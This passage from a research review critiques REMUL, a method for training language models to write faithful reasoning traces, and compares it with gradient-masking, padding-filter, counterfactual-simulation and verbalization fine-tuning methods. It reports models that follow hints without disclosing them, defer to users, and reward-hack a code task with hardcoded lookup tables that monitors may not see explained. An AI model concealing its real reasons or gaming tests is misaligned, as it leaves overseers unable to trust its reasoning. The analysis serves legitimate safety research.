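| Faithfulness only | 61.8 / 28.4 | 70.6 / 28.9 | 80.1 / 60.5 | 67.1 / 74.5 | +4.1 / −3.2 |
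| Correctness only | 53.8 / 34.5 | 65.7 / 38.3 | 72.8 / 65.4 | 62.1 / 77.8 | −2.3 / +2.8 |
| MAT-Steer | 58.1 / 32.6 | 68.9 / 31.8 | 78.3 / 66.2 | 63.4 / 77.1 | +1.3 / +0.7 |
| Direct hint training | 71.2 / 26.1 | 79.5 / 27.8 | 87.6 / 58.7 | 75.4 / 72.8 | +12.6 / −4.9 |
| **REMUL** | 59.3 / 33.3 | 70.1 / 35.7 | 79.5 / 65.8 | 64.6 / 77.3 | +2.5 / +1.8 |

| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | BBEH | ZLB | MuSR | FOLIO | Average change |
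|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.2 / 26.6 | 61.6 / 27.4 | 65.1 / 72.3 | 54.8 / 79.8 | |
| Faithfulness only | 49.8 / 23.5 | 65.0 / 26.3 | 68.2 / 67.0 | 58.4 / 80.4 | +3.7 / −2.2 |
| Correctness only | 44.1 / 29.1 | 61.7 / 32.3 | 62.0 / 73.9 | 53.5 / 83.0 | −1.4 / +3.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 46.0 / 26.9 | 62.2 / 26.9 | 66.4 / 73.1 | 53.9 / 80.6 | +0.5 / +0.4 |
| Direct hint training | 53.4 / 21.8 | 70.8 / 24.1 | 73.0 / 65.3 | 65.3 / 78.2 | +9.0 / −4.2 |
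| **REMUL** | 48.6 / 28.2 | 64.3 / 30.6 | 67.7 / 71.6 | 56.2 / 81.7 | +2.5 / +1.5 |

REMUL's hint attribution is 1.4 to 3.4 points higher than the untrained speaker's in all eight combinations of speaker and benchmark. Accuracy is higher in six of them, unchanged for Qwen on MuSR, and 0.7 points lower for Phi-4 on MuSR.

Runs trained for a single aim mostly beat REMUL at that aim. The faithfulness-only run has higher hint attribution than REMUL in all eight combinations, and the correctness-only run has higher accuracy in seven. The exception is Qwen on MuSR, where REMUL leads by 0.4 points, or one question.

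REMUL still does better than a random mixture of the two single-aim models. A developer with both models could send each question to one of them at random and get a weighted average of their scores. To match REMUL's average accuracy for Qwen, the developer would have to send 84% of questions to the correctness-only model. Average hint attribution would then be about 1.2 points below the untrained model's, while REMUL's is 2.5 points above it. For Phi-4, the matching mixture would raise hint attribution by about 0.1 points over the untrained model, while REMUL raises it by 2.5.

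REMUL also had the answer-only stage, which neither single-aim run received, so its lead over this mixture doesn't show that the listeners caused the improvement. MAT-Steer, which involves no training, also beats the mixture by about 1.4 points for Qwen, but falls 0.8 points short of it for Phi-4.

### Could the gains be chance?

For Qwen, the paper gives the number of answers that changed under the hint. Multiplying that number by the attribution rates gives the number of traces that mention the hint. The table shows totals across the four benchmarks.

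| Qwen3-14B | Answers changed | Trace mentions hint | Hint attribution | Changed, no mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,551 | 1,046 | 67.4% | 505 |
| Faithfulness only | 1,566 | 1,112 | 71.0% | 454 |
| Correctness only | 1,489 | 977 | 65.6% | 512 |
| MAT-Steer | 1,537 | 1,060 | 69.0% | 477 |
| Direct hint training | 1,769 | 1,410 | 79.7% | 359 |
| **REMUL** | 1,565 | 1,099 | 70.2% | 466 |

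If the traces are independent, REMUL's rise from 67.4% to 70.2% is about 1.7 times its standard error, a z score of 1.7. Researchers usually want a z score of at least 1.96 before they rule out chance. About 80% of the changed answers come from ZLB. On the other three benchmarks together, the hint changed 304 answers for each model, and the number of traces mentioning it rose from 207 to 215. On BBEH alone, it rose by one.

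The Phi-4 results add some support. The paper doesn't give the counts for Phi-4, but if the hint changed about as many answers as it did for Qwen, Phi-4's gain has a z score of about 1.5. The combined z score for the two speakers would then be about 2.3, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 2% of the time. This probably overstates the evidence a little, since both speakers answered the same questions. I think the measured rate did rise slightly, but these results don't establish why.

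Some other comparisons for Qwen are clearer. The z score is 2.2 for the faithfulness-only run against the untrained model, and 2.7 for REMUL against the correctness-only run. REMUL leads MAT-Steer by 1.2 points on every benchmark, but the pooled z score is only 0.8. On this evidence, a developer who cares only about hint attribution can't tell whether REMUL is better than steering, which takes far less compute.

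The faithfulness-only run also shows why the counts matter. Qwen's hint attribution rate rose most on BBEH (5.1 points) and FOLIO (4.1 points), but the number of traces that mention the hint stayed at 34 on BBEH and fell from 63 to 57 on FOLIO. The rates rose because the number of changed answers fell from 60 to 55 on BBEH and from 100 to 85 on FOLIO.

A study needs about 3,750 changed answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of three points from this starting rate at the usual 5% significance threshold. Hints changed about 40% of Qwen's answers, so getting that many would take more than 9,000 questions. REMUL's tests produced about 1,550 changed answers, which gives about a 44% chance of detecting such a rise. A failure to reach significance is therefore weak evidence against REMUL.

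The accuracy results on ZLB are more reliable because they use all 3,259 questions. Qwen's gain of 3.1 points has a z score of about 2.6, and Phi-4's gain of 3.2 points has a z score of about 2.8. These values assume that the questions are independent. *ZebraLogic* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, describes 1,000 puzzles, so REMUL's version probably has about three questions per puzzle. A model that misreads a puzzle may get all of its questions wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same puzzle, Qwen's z score would drop to about 2.0. Comparing the two models question by question would recover some of the lost precision.

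On the smaller benchmarks, REMUL's accuracy gains for Qwen come to about two questions on BBEH and four on FOLIO.

None of these calculations covers the randomness of training. Sivakumaran and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so readers can't tell how much the results would differ in a second run with the same settings. Their accuracy of 65.8% on 250 questions looks like an average over several test passes, since a single pass can't produce 164.5 correct answers. Such averaging would reduce the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from training.

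### What the benchmarks tested

The clearest accuracy gain is on ZLB, but Qwen's starting score there is strangely low. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest Qwen3 model scored 80.3% on ZebraLogic with reasoning and 37.7% without. In REMUL, Qwen3-14B scored 32.6% before training, with reasoning on. It is a much smaller model, and the question formats may differ, but a multiple-choice question about one detail of a puzzle shouldn't be harder than solving the whole puzzle. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%.

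The generation settings could be part of the reason. Sivakumaran and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. To solve a logic puzzle, the model has to keep repeating the same names, colours and house numbers. For reasoning mode, the Qwen developers list a penalty of this general kind only for two creative-writing benchmarks, and they let the model write up to 32,768 tokens on most tests. The REMUL paper doesn't state its output limit.

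If many of the untrained model's traces broke down or hit the length limit, some of the accuracy gain may come from the trained model finishing more often. REMUL shortened ZLB traces by only 0.8%, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because a hard length limit would hide most changes in length. Reporting the number of outputs without a readable answer before and after training would show whether the explanation is correct.

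The BBEH score may also reflect a narrower range of reasoning than the full benchmark covers. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 tasks that cover many kinds of reasoning. Each task has 200 questions except Disambiguation QA, which has 120 and asks what a pronoun refers to. Sivakumaran and colleagues say they kept only the multiple-choice questions, which left 120. Other BBEH tasks, such as one on geometric shapes, also list lettered options, so a filter for multiple choice should have kept more. Their paper doesn't name the tasks they kept, so all 120 questions could be about pronouns.

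### What counted as mentioning the hint

REMUL's hint test searches each trace for ten phrases. This kind of search can give a very different result from a model judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied both methods to the same traces from 12 reasoning models. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the study counted only answers that switched to it. For sycophancy hints, in which someone suggests an answer, a keyword search found acknowledgements in 96.8% of the 2,034 traces, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found them in 53.9%.

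Young also tried a combined method, in which other language models judged the traces that the keywords missed. This method accepted 883 sycophancy traces that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the combined method rejected. In *Lie to Me*, which supplied the traces, Young compared the judges with each other and not with hand labels, so the gap doesn't establish that Sonnet was right, but it does show that mentioning a suggestion and relying on it are easy to confuse.

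A constant error would cancel out when comparing REMUL with the untrained model. But the error varied widely across Young's 12 models, with the combined method scoring as much as 30.6 points above Sonnet for one model and 9.1 below it for another. The error should differ much less between two versions of the same model, but if training changed how the model words its traces, a resulting shift of 2.5 points in the error would be enough to produce REMUL's gain.

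The hinted prompt contains the word "Hint", which is on the list of phrases, so a trace that restates the prompt passes the test. If training with listeners taught the speaker to restate the question more fully before reasoning, hint attribution would rise with no change in honesty. A judge could check this by reading the existing traces, without any new training.

### Which answer the hint suggested

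The published prompt template puts the correct answer in every hint, yet at least 58 or so answers on MuSR must have changed from right to wrong. On FOLIO, untrained Qwen got about 50 of the 202 questions wrong but changed 100 answers, so at least 50 of those changes must also have been from right to wrong. Running the plain prompt twice would show how many answers change without a hint.

The paper's sycophancy results make the template harder to believe. A table reports how often the model changed its answer to match the hint, averaged over the four benchmarks. The first row below comes from the counts of changed answers, and the last row is the difference between the other two.

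| Share of all questions | Untrained Qwen3-14B | REMUL |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Changed to the hinted answer | 38.6% | 41.8% |
| Changed to another answer | 10.2% | 7.0% |

If every hint named the correct answer, a model could switch to it only on questions that it first got wrong. For REMUL, that limits switching to 34.2% of questions on MuSR and 22.7% on FOLIO. On BBEH and ZLB, the limit is the share of answers that changed, 49.2% and 38.7%. The average could then be at most 36.2%, but the reported sycophancy figure is 41.8%. The untrained model's limit is 36.8%, also below its reported 38.6%. Either some hints named wrong answers, or the sycophancy figures come from a different experiment. The paper's text does describe a different experiment, in which the researchers gave the model a simple rebuttal on AMPS, a set of maths problems.

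Taken at face value, the sycophancy table suggests that REMUL's whole gain in hint attribution could come from following hints more often than the untrained model, not from being more open about them. A model probably mentions a hint more often when it switches to the hinted answer than when it switches to another answer. Suppose both models mention the hint in 74% of switches to the hinted answer and in 36% of other changes. Hint attribution would then be 66.0% for the untrained model and 68.5% for REMUL, almost exactly the reported averages of 65.9% and 68.4%.

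Those two rates are invented, and other rates would fit equally well. In the extreme case, where every mention comes from a switch to the hinted answer, the share of those switches in which the model disclosed the hint would have fallen from about 84% to 80%. The rise in sycophancy is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Sivakumaran and colleagues acknowledge that a model may score higher on hint attribution because it defers more to users. To distinguish greater deference from a greater tendency to disclose hints, they would need to report attribution for switches to the hinted answer alone.

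Measuring the failure rate across all 3,831 questions partly avoids the problem. The share on which Qwen's answer changed without any mention of the hint fell from 13.2% to 12.2% with REMUL. Users should worry about this failure most, and the drop has a z score of about 1.3.

### Reliance on the trace

The AOC tests don't depend on hints, so they are the main independent evidence that REMUL made Qwen's traces more faithful. Each cell lists the early-answering AOC first and the added-mistake AOC second.

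| Qwen3-14B | BBEH | ZLB | MuSR | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.580 / 0.621 | 0.520 / 0.793 | 0.332 / 0.708 | 0.284 / 0.667 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.665 / 0.672 | 0.587 / 0.838 | 0.330 / 0.731 | 0.350 / 0.714 |
| Correctness only | 0.518 / 0.598 | 0.474 / 0.778 | 0.317 / 0.694 | 0.247 / 0.648 |
| MAT-Steer | 0.644 / 0.649 | 0.527 / 0.808 | 0.336 / 0.722 | 0.320 / 0.674 |
| Direct hint training | 0.503 / 0.587 | 0.481 / 0.771 | 0.304 / 0.688 | 0.268 / 0.641 |
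| **REMUL** | 0.626 / 0.661 | 0.566 / 0.826 | 0.325 / 0.722 | 0.332 / 0.703 |

REMUL raised early-answering AOC by nearly 0.05 on three benchmarks and lowered it by 0.007 on MuSR. Added-mistake AOC rose on all four. Direct hint training raised hint attribution by 12.6 points but lowered early-answering AOC by 0.040 on average. Sivakumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that listener training may get closer to the cause of unfaithfulness, whereas hint training treats one symptom. This is the paper's best argument for REMUL, because hint attribution and early-answering AOC both improved even though the listeners' reward refers to neither hints nor early answers.

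MAT-Steer again comes close to REMUL. Its average gain in early-answering AOC is 0.028, against REMUL's 0.033, and it scores higher on BBEH and MuSR. REMUL has a clearer lead on added mistakes, with 0.031 against MAT-Steer's 0.016.

REMUL's gain of 0.046 on ZLB is at least 3.7 standard errors if the questions are independent. This calculation uses the largest possible standard deviation, 0.5, because each question contributes a value between 0 and 1 to the early-answering curve. The gain is the same size on BBEH and slightly larger on FOLIO, but these benchmarks are so small that the same cautious calculation gives less than one standard error for each.

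Bentham and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to look less faithful on their normalized measure, and a curve scored against the answer key has the same bias. This bias can't explain REMUL's AOC gains on BBEH, ZLB and FOLIO, where accuracy also rose by 2.0 to 3.1 points, and it may have made those gains look smaller. It better explains the fall in AOC in the correctness-only run. On FOLIO, that run's higher accuracy would by itself lower an answer-key AOC from 0.284 to 0.260, about two thirds of the fall to 0.247.

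It is still unclear whether the researchers scored these curves against the answer key or, like Lanham and colleagues, against the model's own final answer. The next table shows what untrained Qwen's early-answering values would imply under different readings.

| Untrained Qwen3-14B | BBEH | ZLB | MuSR | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the full trace | 31.3% | 32.6% | 65.8% | 75.3% |
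| Average height of the curve, if not normalized | 42.0% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Average accuracy, if divided by full-trace accuracy | 13.1% | 15.6% | 44.0% | 53.9% |

If the curve shows plain accuracy, the model did better with shortened traces than with full ones on three of the four benchmarks. That could happen if the full traces often ended without a readable answer, which would also help explain the low score on ZLB. If the researchers divided by full-trace accuracy, the model averaged 44.0% on MuSR, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two suspects in the prompt.

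Agreement with the final answer fits the early-answering values best, but it fits the added-mistake values less well. An AOC of 0.708 on MuSR would mean that the model kept its original answer only 29% of the time, so the inserted errors usually reversed a choice between two suspects. Models that check their own work should change their answers less often than that, unless the errors were very large or many continuations had no readable answer.

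Comparisons between versions of Qwen can still be informative if the researchers scored every version in the same way. The scores themselves don't show how much of the trace the model needs, and they aren't comparable with Lanham and colleagues' values, which came from traces that averaged four sentences.

### Legibility, length and backtracking

The legibility rater gave REMUL an average score of 94.1, compared with 93.2 for the untrained model, 94.7 for the faithfulness-only run and 91.1 for the correctness-only run. If these scores are percentages of the rater's maximum of 4, REMUL's gain over the untrained model is equivalent to one trace in 28 moving up one grade. Most of the gain comes from ZLB, where the score rose by 2.4 points, while on FOLIO the score fell by 0.3. Correctness-only training lowered legibility on every benchmark, by 1.7 to 2.5 points.

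Rewarding traces that other models can follow should make them more legible, and the rater is itself a language model. The gain in legibility supports the claim that the first stage of training works, but it adds little evidence that the traces are faithful.

Sivakumaran and colleagues also link REMUL's improvements to shorter, more direct reasoning. They counted phrases that often signal backtracking, such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "Maybe". Readers can compare the changes in these counts from untrained Qwen to REMUL with the changes in faithfulness scores.

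| Change with REMUL | BBEH | ZLB | MuSR | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | −5.9% | −0.8% | +2.6% | −8.0% |
| Backtracking phrases per trace | −15% | −4% | −6% | −16% |
| Hint attribution, in points | +2.6 | +2.8 | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| Early-answering AOC | +0.046 | +0.046 | −0.007 | +0.048 |
| Added-mistake AOC | +0.040 | +0.033 | +0.014 | +0.036 |

Hint attribution improved most on MuSR, where the traces got longer, and least on FOLIO, where they shrank the most. The early-answering results follow the opposite pattern. Four benchmarks are too few to establish either relationship, but they don't support the idea that shorter traces disclose more.

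The added-mistake test gives a model a lower score for catching the inserted error, so a model that rechecks less often will carry more errors through to the end and look more faithful. Backtracking fell even relative to the length of the trace, by 3% to 10%, and the two benchmarks with the largest drops also had the largest gains in added-mistake AOC. Some of that gain may therefore reflect a loss of self-correction, which few users would want. Reading the traces in which REMUL accepts an error that the untrained model had caught would help show how much of the gain came from this loss.

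Two further measures changed very little. Qwen's expected calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right, fell from 0.225 to 0.217. On a test of whether the model can predict that it will solve a problem, the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.70, though the paper doesn't name the scale.

### Mismatches and missing results

Several statements in the paper's text don't match its tables.

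| Statement in the text | Value in the tables |
|---|---|
| REMUL improves Qwen's accuracy by up to 2.1 points | 3.1 points, on ZLB |
| REMUL improves Phi-4's hint attribution by up to 2.7 points | 3.4 points, on BBEH |
| Early-answering AOC rises by up to 4.6 points (0.046) | 4.8 points, on FOLIO |
| Backtracking falls most on BBEH and ZLB, by 0.63 and 0.61 phrases | 0.67 on BBEH and 0.61 on FOLIO, but 0.19 on ZLB |
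| REMUL has the lowest average calibration error | The faithfulness-only run has the same average |
| MAT-Steer consistently improves hint attribution | It fell by 0.9 points for Phi-4 on FOLIO |

The first three understate REMUL's results, so they look like leftovers from earlier drafts rather than attempts to make the method look better. The abstract's claim that REMUL "consistently and substantially improves" all three faithfulness measures matters more. Early-answering AOC fell on MuSR, and gains of two or three points in hint attribution are hard to call substantial.

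For Phi-4, the paper reports only accuracy and hint attribution. The AOC tests, legibility ratings, trace lengths, sycophancy rates and listener ablations all come from Qwen. The evidence that REMUL increases reliance on the trace therefore comes from one training run of one model, and it is statistically secure on only one benchmark.

The paper is a preprint dated February 2026, and no revised version or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October. A full replication would need several training runs per method, but anyone with the trained models could first rerun ZLB without the repetition penalty and with a generous output limit. This would take much less compute and would show whether REMUL's advantage in accuracy and AOC remains when the untrained model can finish its reasoning.

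## Other training methods for the same two aims

REMUL needs three listener models during training, and its reward doesn't test whether the speaker used the trace that the listeners could follow. Other researchers have tried to get faithful reasoning and right answers without listeners. They use "faithful" in different senses, so their results are hard to compare with REMUL's.

### Changing the update and keeping the reward

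Under GRPO, the model writes its outputs, and the training program then runs them through the model again to calculate how to change the weights. Jia and colleagues change only this second pass and keep the outputs, rewards and advantages the same. They view faithfulness as information flow, so they want to stop the model from learning to take its answer straight from the prompt.

In the arithmetic task with the professor's guess, suppose an output copies a correct guess below working that led nowhere. Ordinary GRPO makes that answer more likely, and one easy way to do so is to strengthen the connection between the answer and the guess. Jia and colleagues tried four ways to prevent this:

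- The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the second pass, so they have to draw on the trace. But the model wrote the output with full attention, so the update uses different probabilities from those that produced the text.
- The gradient mask leaves attention as it was but blocks the training signal through the connections from answer to prompt. The update can't strengthen them directly.
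- Trace-only gradients let only the positions of trace tokens contribute to the change in weights. A wrong answer still produces a training signal, but the signal changes how the model processes its trace.
- FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the loss, then makes the update with the distortion in place. This makes the prompt a less dependable source for the answer.

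On the arithmetic task, plain GRPO and most of the interventions brought Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, to about 75% accuracy. A model can reach that level by always copying the guess, so equal accuracy doesn't rule out a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy. On questions where the guess was wrong, the model trained with trace-only gradients was much more accurate than the one trained with plain GRPO, so it had probably learned to do more of the arithmetic.

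The interventions also raised the share of traces that contain the guessed number. This is weak evidence, because a trace that works out the right answer will contain a correct guess whether or not the model copied it. A causal test is more convincing. Jia and colleagues changed the guess in the prompt, separately changed it in the trace, and compared how far the answer probabilities moved:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trace}}| - |\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}{|\mathrm{KL}_{\text{trace}}| + |\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}}|}.$$

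If the divergence is 0.6 after the change to the trace and 0.2 after the change to the prompt, the score is 0.5. With plain GRPO, the score became increasingly negative during training, which means the answer depended more and more on the prompt. With the two masks and trace-only gradients, the score stayed near or above zero. FACT also improved on plain GRPO, but less evenly.

In a code-repair task, the model could pass the visible tests either by fixing the program or by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. With every training method, it soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. The interventions therefore neither stopped the cheating nor reduced accuracy. The lookup table almost never appeared in the traces after plain GRPO or gradient masking, but it often did with the other three methods. In the example that Jia and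 colleagues print, the trace contains generic remarks about edge cases followed by a draft of the hardcoded program. A monitor could catch that draft, though the model never explains what it is doing.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from ordinary maths problems without hints, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was as accurate with trace-only gradients as with plain GRPO throughout training. When Jia and colleagues then added wrong hints to the test questions, both versions followed them about equally often. The plain GRPO version explicitly mentioned the hint less often as training went on, while the trace-only version kept mentioning it at a steady rate.

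They could not run the two masks on this task because both need the full grid of attention scores. A 10,000-token response has 100 million scores per attention head in each layer. Trace-only gradients and FACT work with the faster attention code that avoids storing this grid.

None of the four methods fully prevents a hint in the prompt from affecting the answer without appearing in the written trace, because the internal states of the trace tokens can still carry it. Trace-only gradients might even encourage this, because the method trains those states. The gradient-based faithfulness scores also improved, but they measure almost the same thing that the training restricts, so the behavioural tests should count for more.

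### Filtering out padded traces

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, train against the text that a model writes after its trace already yields the right answer. They call this text reasoning theater and their filter ProFIL. To find such text, they force an early answer after each step and note the first step $c$ at which that answer is correct. For a trace of $T$ steps, the padded share is

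$$\frac{T - c}{T - 1}.$$

A ten-step trace that first yields the right answer after step 4 has a padded share of 6/9, or 67%. A trace that never yields the right answer scores zero.

The forced answers serve only to label examples for a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. During GRPO, a frozen copy of the original model reads each output and the probe scores the copy's activations. The trained model therefore can't lower its score by changing its own activations. It has to change the text. If the probe's average score $\bar p_i$ for output $i$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the output gets neither reward nor advantage:

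$$\tilde r_i = \mathbb{1}[\bar p_i < \tau]\, r_i, \qquad \hat A_i = \mathbb{1}[\bar p_i < \tau]\, \frac{\tilde r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\tilde r)}{\operatorname{std}(\tilde r)}.$$

Suppose four of eight outputs are correct, and the filter flags two of the correct ones as padded. Plain GRPO would give each correct output an advantage of $+1$ and each wrong one $-1$. With the filter, the two concise correct outputs each get $+1.73$, the four wrong ones $-0.58$, and the two padded ones 0. The update therefore ignores padded outputs rather than penalizing them.

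This also discards correct solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, plain-GRPO traces in the top third for padding scores were correct about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for those in the bottom third. Parekh and Goyal interpret this as a habit of displaying confidence once the model has the solution. Part of the pattern must come from their definition, though, because a trace that never reaches the right answer can't count as padded.

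They trained two DeepSeek models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using one run per condition. The table compares the final models. For ToolUse, which tests whether a model calls the right tool with the right arguments, the padding figures are the average padded share of a trace. The other padding figures are the share of traces that the probe flags.

| | Padding, plain GRPO | Padding, ProFIL | Accuracy, plain GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
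|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| ToolUse | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Padding fell by a large amount only on LiveCodeBench, from 35 of 131 traces to 10. The best validation accuracy there during training, with several answers sampled per problem, rose from 0.30 to 0.37, but the accuracy of the final models, always taking the most probable token, fell from 0.214 to 0.183. Neither difference is good evidence of a change in accuracy, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck and the final scores differ by only four problems, about 0.6 standard errors.

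The size of the reduction also depends on the cutoff. The table counts a LiveCodeBench trace as padded if the probe's score is at least 0.9. At a cutoff of 0.2, which the filter used in training, the padded share fell from 42.0% to 26.7%, and at 0.05 it fell from 48.9% to 40.5%. In a separate control, Parekh and Goyal steered a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Without steering, the padding score was 0.080. If that was the model before reinforcement learning, ProFIL mainly kept training from adding padding and removed little that was already there.

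On GSM8K, the filter had almost nothing to remove, at least by the end of training. Only three of 500 traces from plain GRPO were padded. The accuracy gain of 5.2 points is about two standard errors, but differences between training runs are a more likely cause than the removal of so few traces.

The model might have learned to get better probe scores without writing less padding, so Parekh and Goyal also used judges without access to those scores. GPT-4.1 rated 49% of LiveCodeBench traces as faithful after plain GRPO and 73% after ProFIL. A judge that compared traces side by side found the plain-GRPO trace more padded in 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs and 71% of GSM8K pairs. The probe would suggest a larger difference on LiveCodeBench than on GSM8K, so the judge and the probe don't seem to measure quite the same thing.

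A length penalty did not work as a substitute. It shortened LiveCodeBench traces more than ProFIL did, but the padded share rose to 37.4%.

Parekh and Goyal train for a property they call temporal faithfulness, which they say doesn't show whether the visible steps caused the answer. For example, a one-line trace that copies the professor's guess has no padding. Their definition also counts any check after the first correct answer as padding. Such a check adds nothing when the answer was already right, but that information isn't available to the model in advance. Kang and colleagues found small gains from checking, so discouraging it could lower accuracy somewhat.

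### Predicting the answer to a changed prompt

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a trace if it helps another model, the simulator, predict how the trained model would answer a different prompt. In the main experiments, the trained model answers a question that includes a cue, such as a professor's opinion. The simulator reads the question, the trace and the answer, then predicts how the trained model would answer without the cue.

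Suppose the options are A and B, and the model answers B with the cue and A without it. The simulator has to predict the answer without the cue. A trace that argues for B from the facts leads it to predict B, which is wrong, while a trace that attributes the answer to the professor's cue lets it correctly predict A. If the model would have answered B anyway, the second trace would mislead the simulator, so the model can't do well by always citing the cue. REMUL's listeners can't distinguish these cases because they see the same prompt as the speaker.

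Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The model answers each question with and without the cue.
2. The simulator tries to predict the answer without the cue. If it succeeds, the trace counts as faithful.
3. The model rewrites each unfaithful trace to say that the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts until the simulator succeeds.
4. The update makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

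The loss for a faithful trace and answer $(c^+, a^+)$ and an unfaithful pair $(c^-, a^-)$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p_\theta(c^+, a^+ \mid x) - 0.4\, R \log\left(1 - p_\theta(c^-, a^- \mid x) + \epsilon\right),$$

where $R$ depends on whether the trace helped or misled the simulator compared with seeing the answer alone, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Read literally, the second term would do almost nothing, because the probability of any whole trace is tiny. A developer who reimplements the method should check whether the public code applies it token by token. Hase and Potts also train on some of the model's ordinary outputs for the prompts without cues, to keep those answers from drifting.

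Their main score is the G-mean, the square root of the product that Xiong and colleagues use. It falls when the simulator misses a cue's influence or wrongly reports one. Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator catches. On SNLI, training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b raised recall from 12% to 87%, with false positives below 3%, which raised the G-mean from about 34% to about 92%. Across four datasets, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. Prompting was much less effective, even when the prompt described the simulation test.

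Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points. The method gives no reward for correct answers, and Hase and Potts suspect that adding one would easily repair the loss, but they did not test this. REMUL gives reason for caution, because its balanced reward, which added correctness to the matching reward, worked poorly. Pres and colleagues recommend pairing any consistency objective with an ordinary task objective to rule out trivial solutions, such as a model that is very easy to simulate because it answers A to everything.

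Rewriting traces worked better than reinforcement learning on the same reward. It reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On cues absent from training, rewriting scored 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while the average after rewriting was 133.

Rewriting may teach the model only to say that it is deferring to the user, without changing how it decides. In one published example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last doughnut was morally unacceptable and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model called the act minor in its trace and concluded that it was acceptable. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, said it would defer to the user, and gave the same answer. The model first wrote this kind of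 admission because it was instructed to, but the trace comes before the answer, so training may also have taught it to decide in the way the trace describes. In either case, a reader of the trace can predict what the model would have said to a user without an opinion.

The gains depend heavily on how the prompt is changed. When the changed prompt was a related question, such as one asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better traces. There was no gain on MMLU. Training on cues also did not transfer to these related questions.

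For Qwen3-235B, training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. So a developer can't assume that a model which admits to following a professor's suggestion will also admit to avoiding an option that the prompt warned it about.

With two options, the main information the simulator needs is whether the cue changed the answer. A trace that includes the cue's influence but gives a false account of every other reason would still earn full reward.

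### Fine-tuning a model to admit influences

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed a simpler version, verbalization fine-tuning, in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. As Hase and Potts describe the method, a language model rewrites the traces in which a monitor missed the influence of a cue, so that they mention that influence. The developer then fine-tunes the original model on the rewritten traces.

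Turpin and colleagues then test the model by training it with reinforcement learning in environments where new cues point to wrong answers that earn a high reward, and checking whether it admits to using the cues. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a summary for the company Scale AI, Siegel (2025) reports that such admissions rose from 11% to 94%. Siegel and Turpin explain that the aim is to get the model to admit reward hacking, not to stop it.

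To measure how much the fine-tuning reduces accuracy, a developer would have to compare accuracy on ordinary questions before and after it. Accuracy in these environments can't be used for this, because a model that learns the reward perfectly will give wrong answers. The design is relevant to REMUL because both train for faithfulness first and for the task second. Here the second stage is full reinforcement learning, which can change the trace directly, so it is a harder test of whether the disclosure lasts than answer-only fine-tuning would be.

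Hase and Potts found that their own method raised the G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. One likely reason for the gap is that verbalization fine-tuning trains on traces that missed an influence and doesn't directly penalize false claims of influence, which lower the G-mean. But the G-mean doesn't test whether disclosure survives later reinforcement learning, which is what Turpin and colleagues designed verbalization fine-tuning for.

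### Rewarding each step for agreeing with a text

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) uses "faithful" in its other sense, agreement with the user's input, and applies it to individual reasoning steps. A step has "context faithfulness" if a supplied text supports it, directly or by valid deduction.

Suppose a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, but the model misreads it and writes in its reasoning trace, "No allergies, so penicillin is safe." If that is why it chose penicillin, the trace is faithful to the model's reasoning even though it contradicts the record. Another trace might quote the record accurately but omit that the model chose the drug because a colleague suggested it. A reward for context faithfulness would penalise the first trace and accept the second.

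Three language models labelled the steps of 160,000 traces. Pham and colleagues trained a scorer to judge each step, using about 6,900 of these traces and favouring those on which the labels agreed. They then ran GRPO with the task reward alone and with the scorer's reward added. The task score is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. The last column is the share of steps that Qwen3.5-27B judged faithful to the text.

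| Qwen3 model | Training | F1, logic questions | F1, multi-document questions | Faithful steps |
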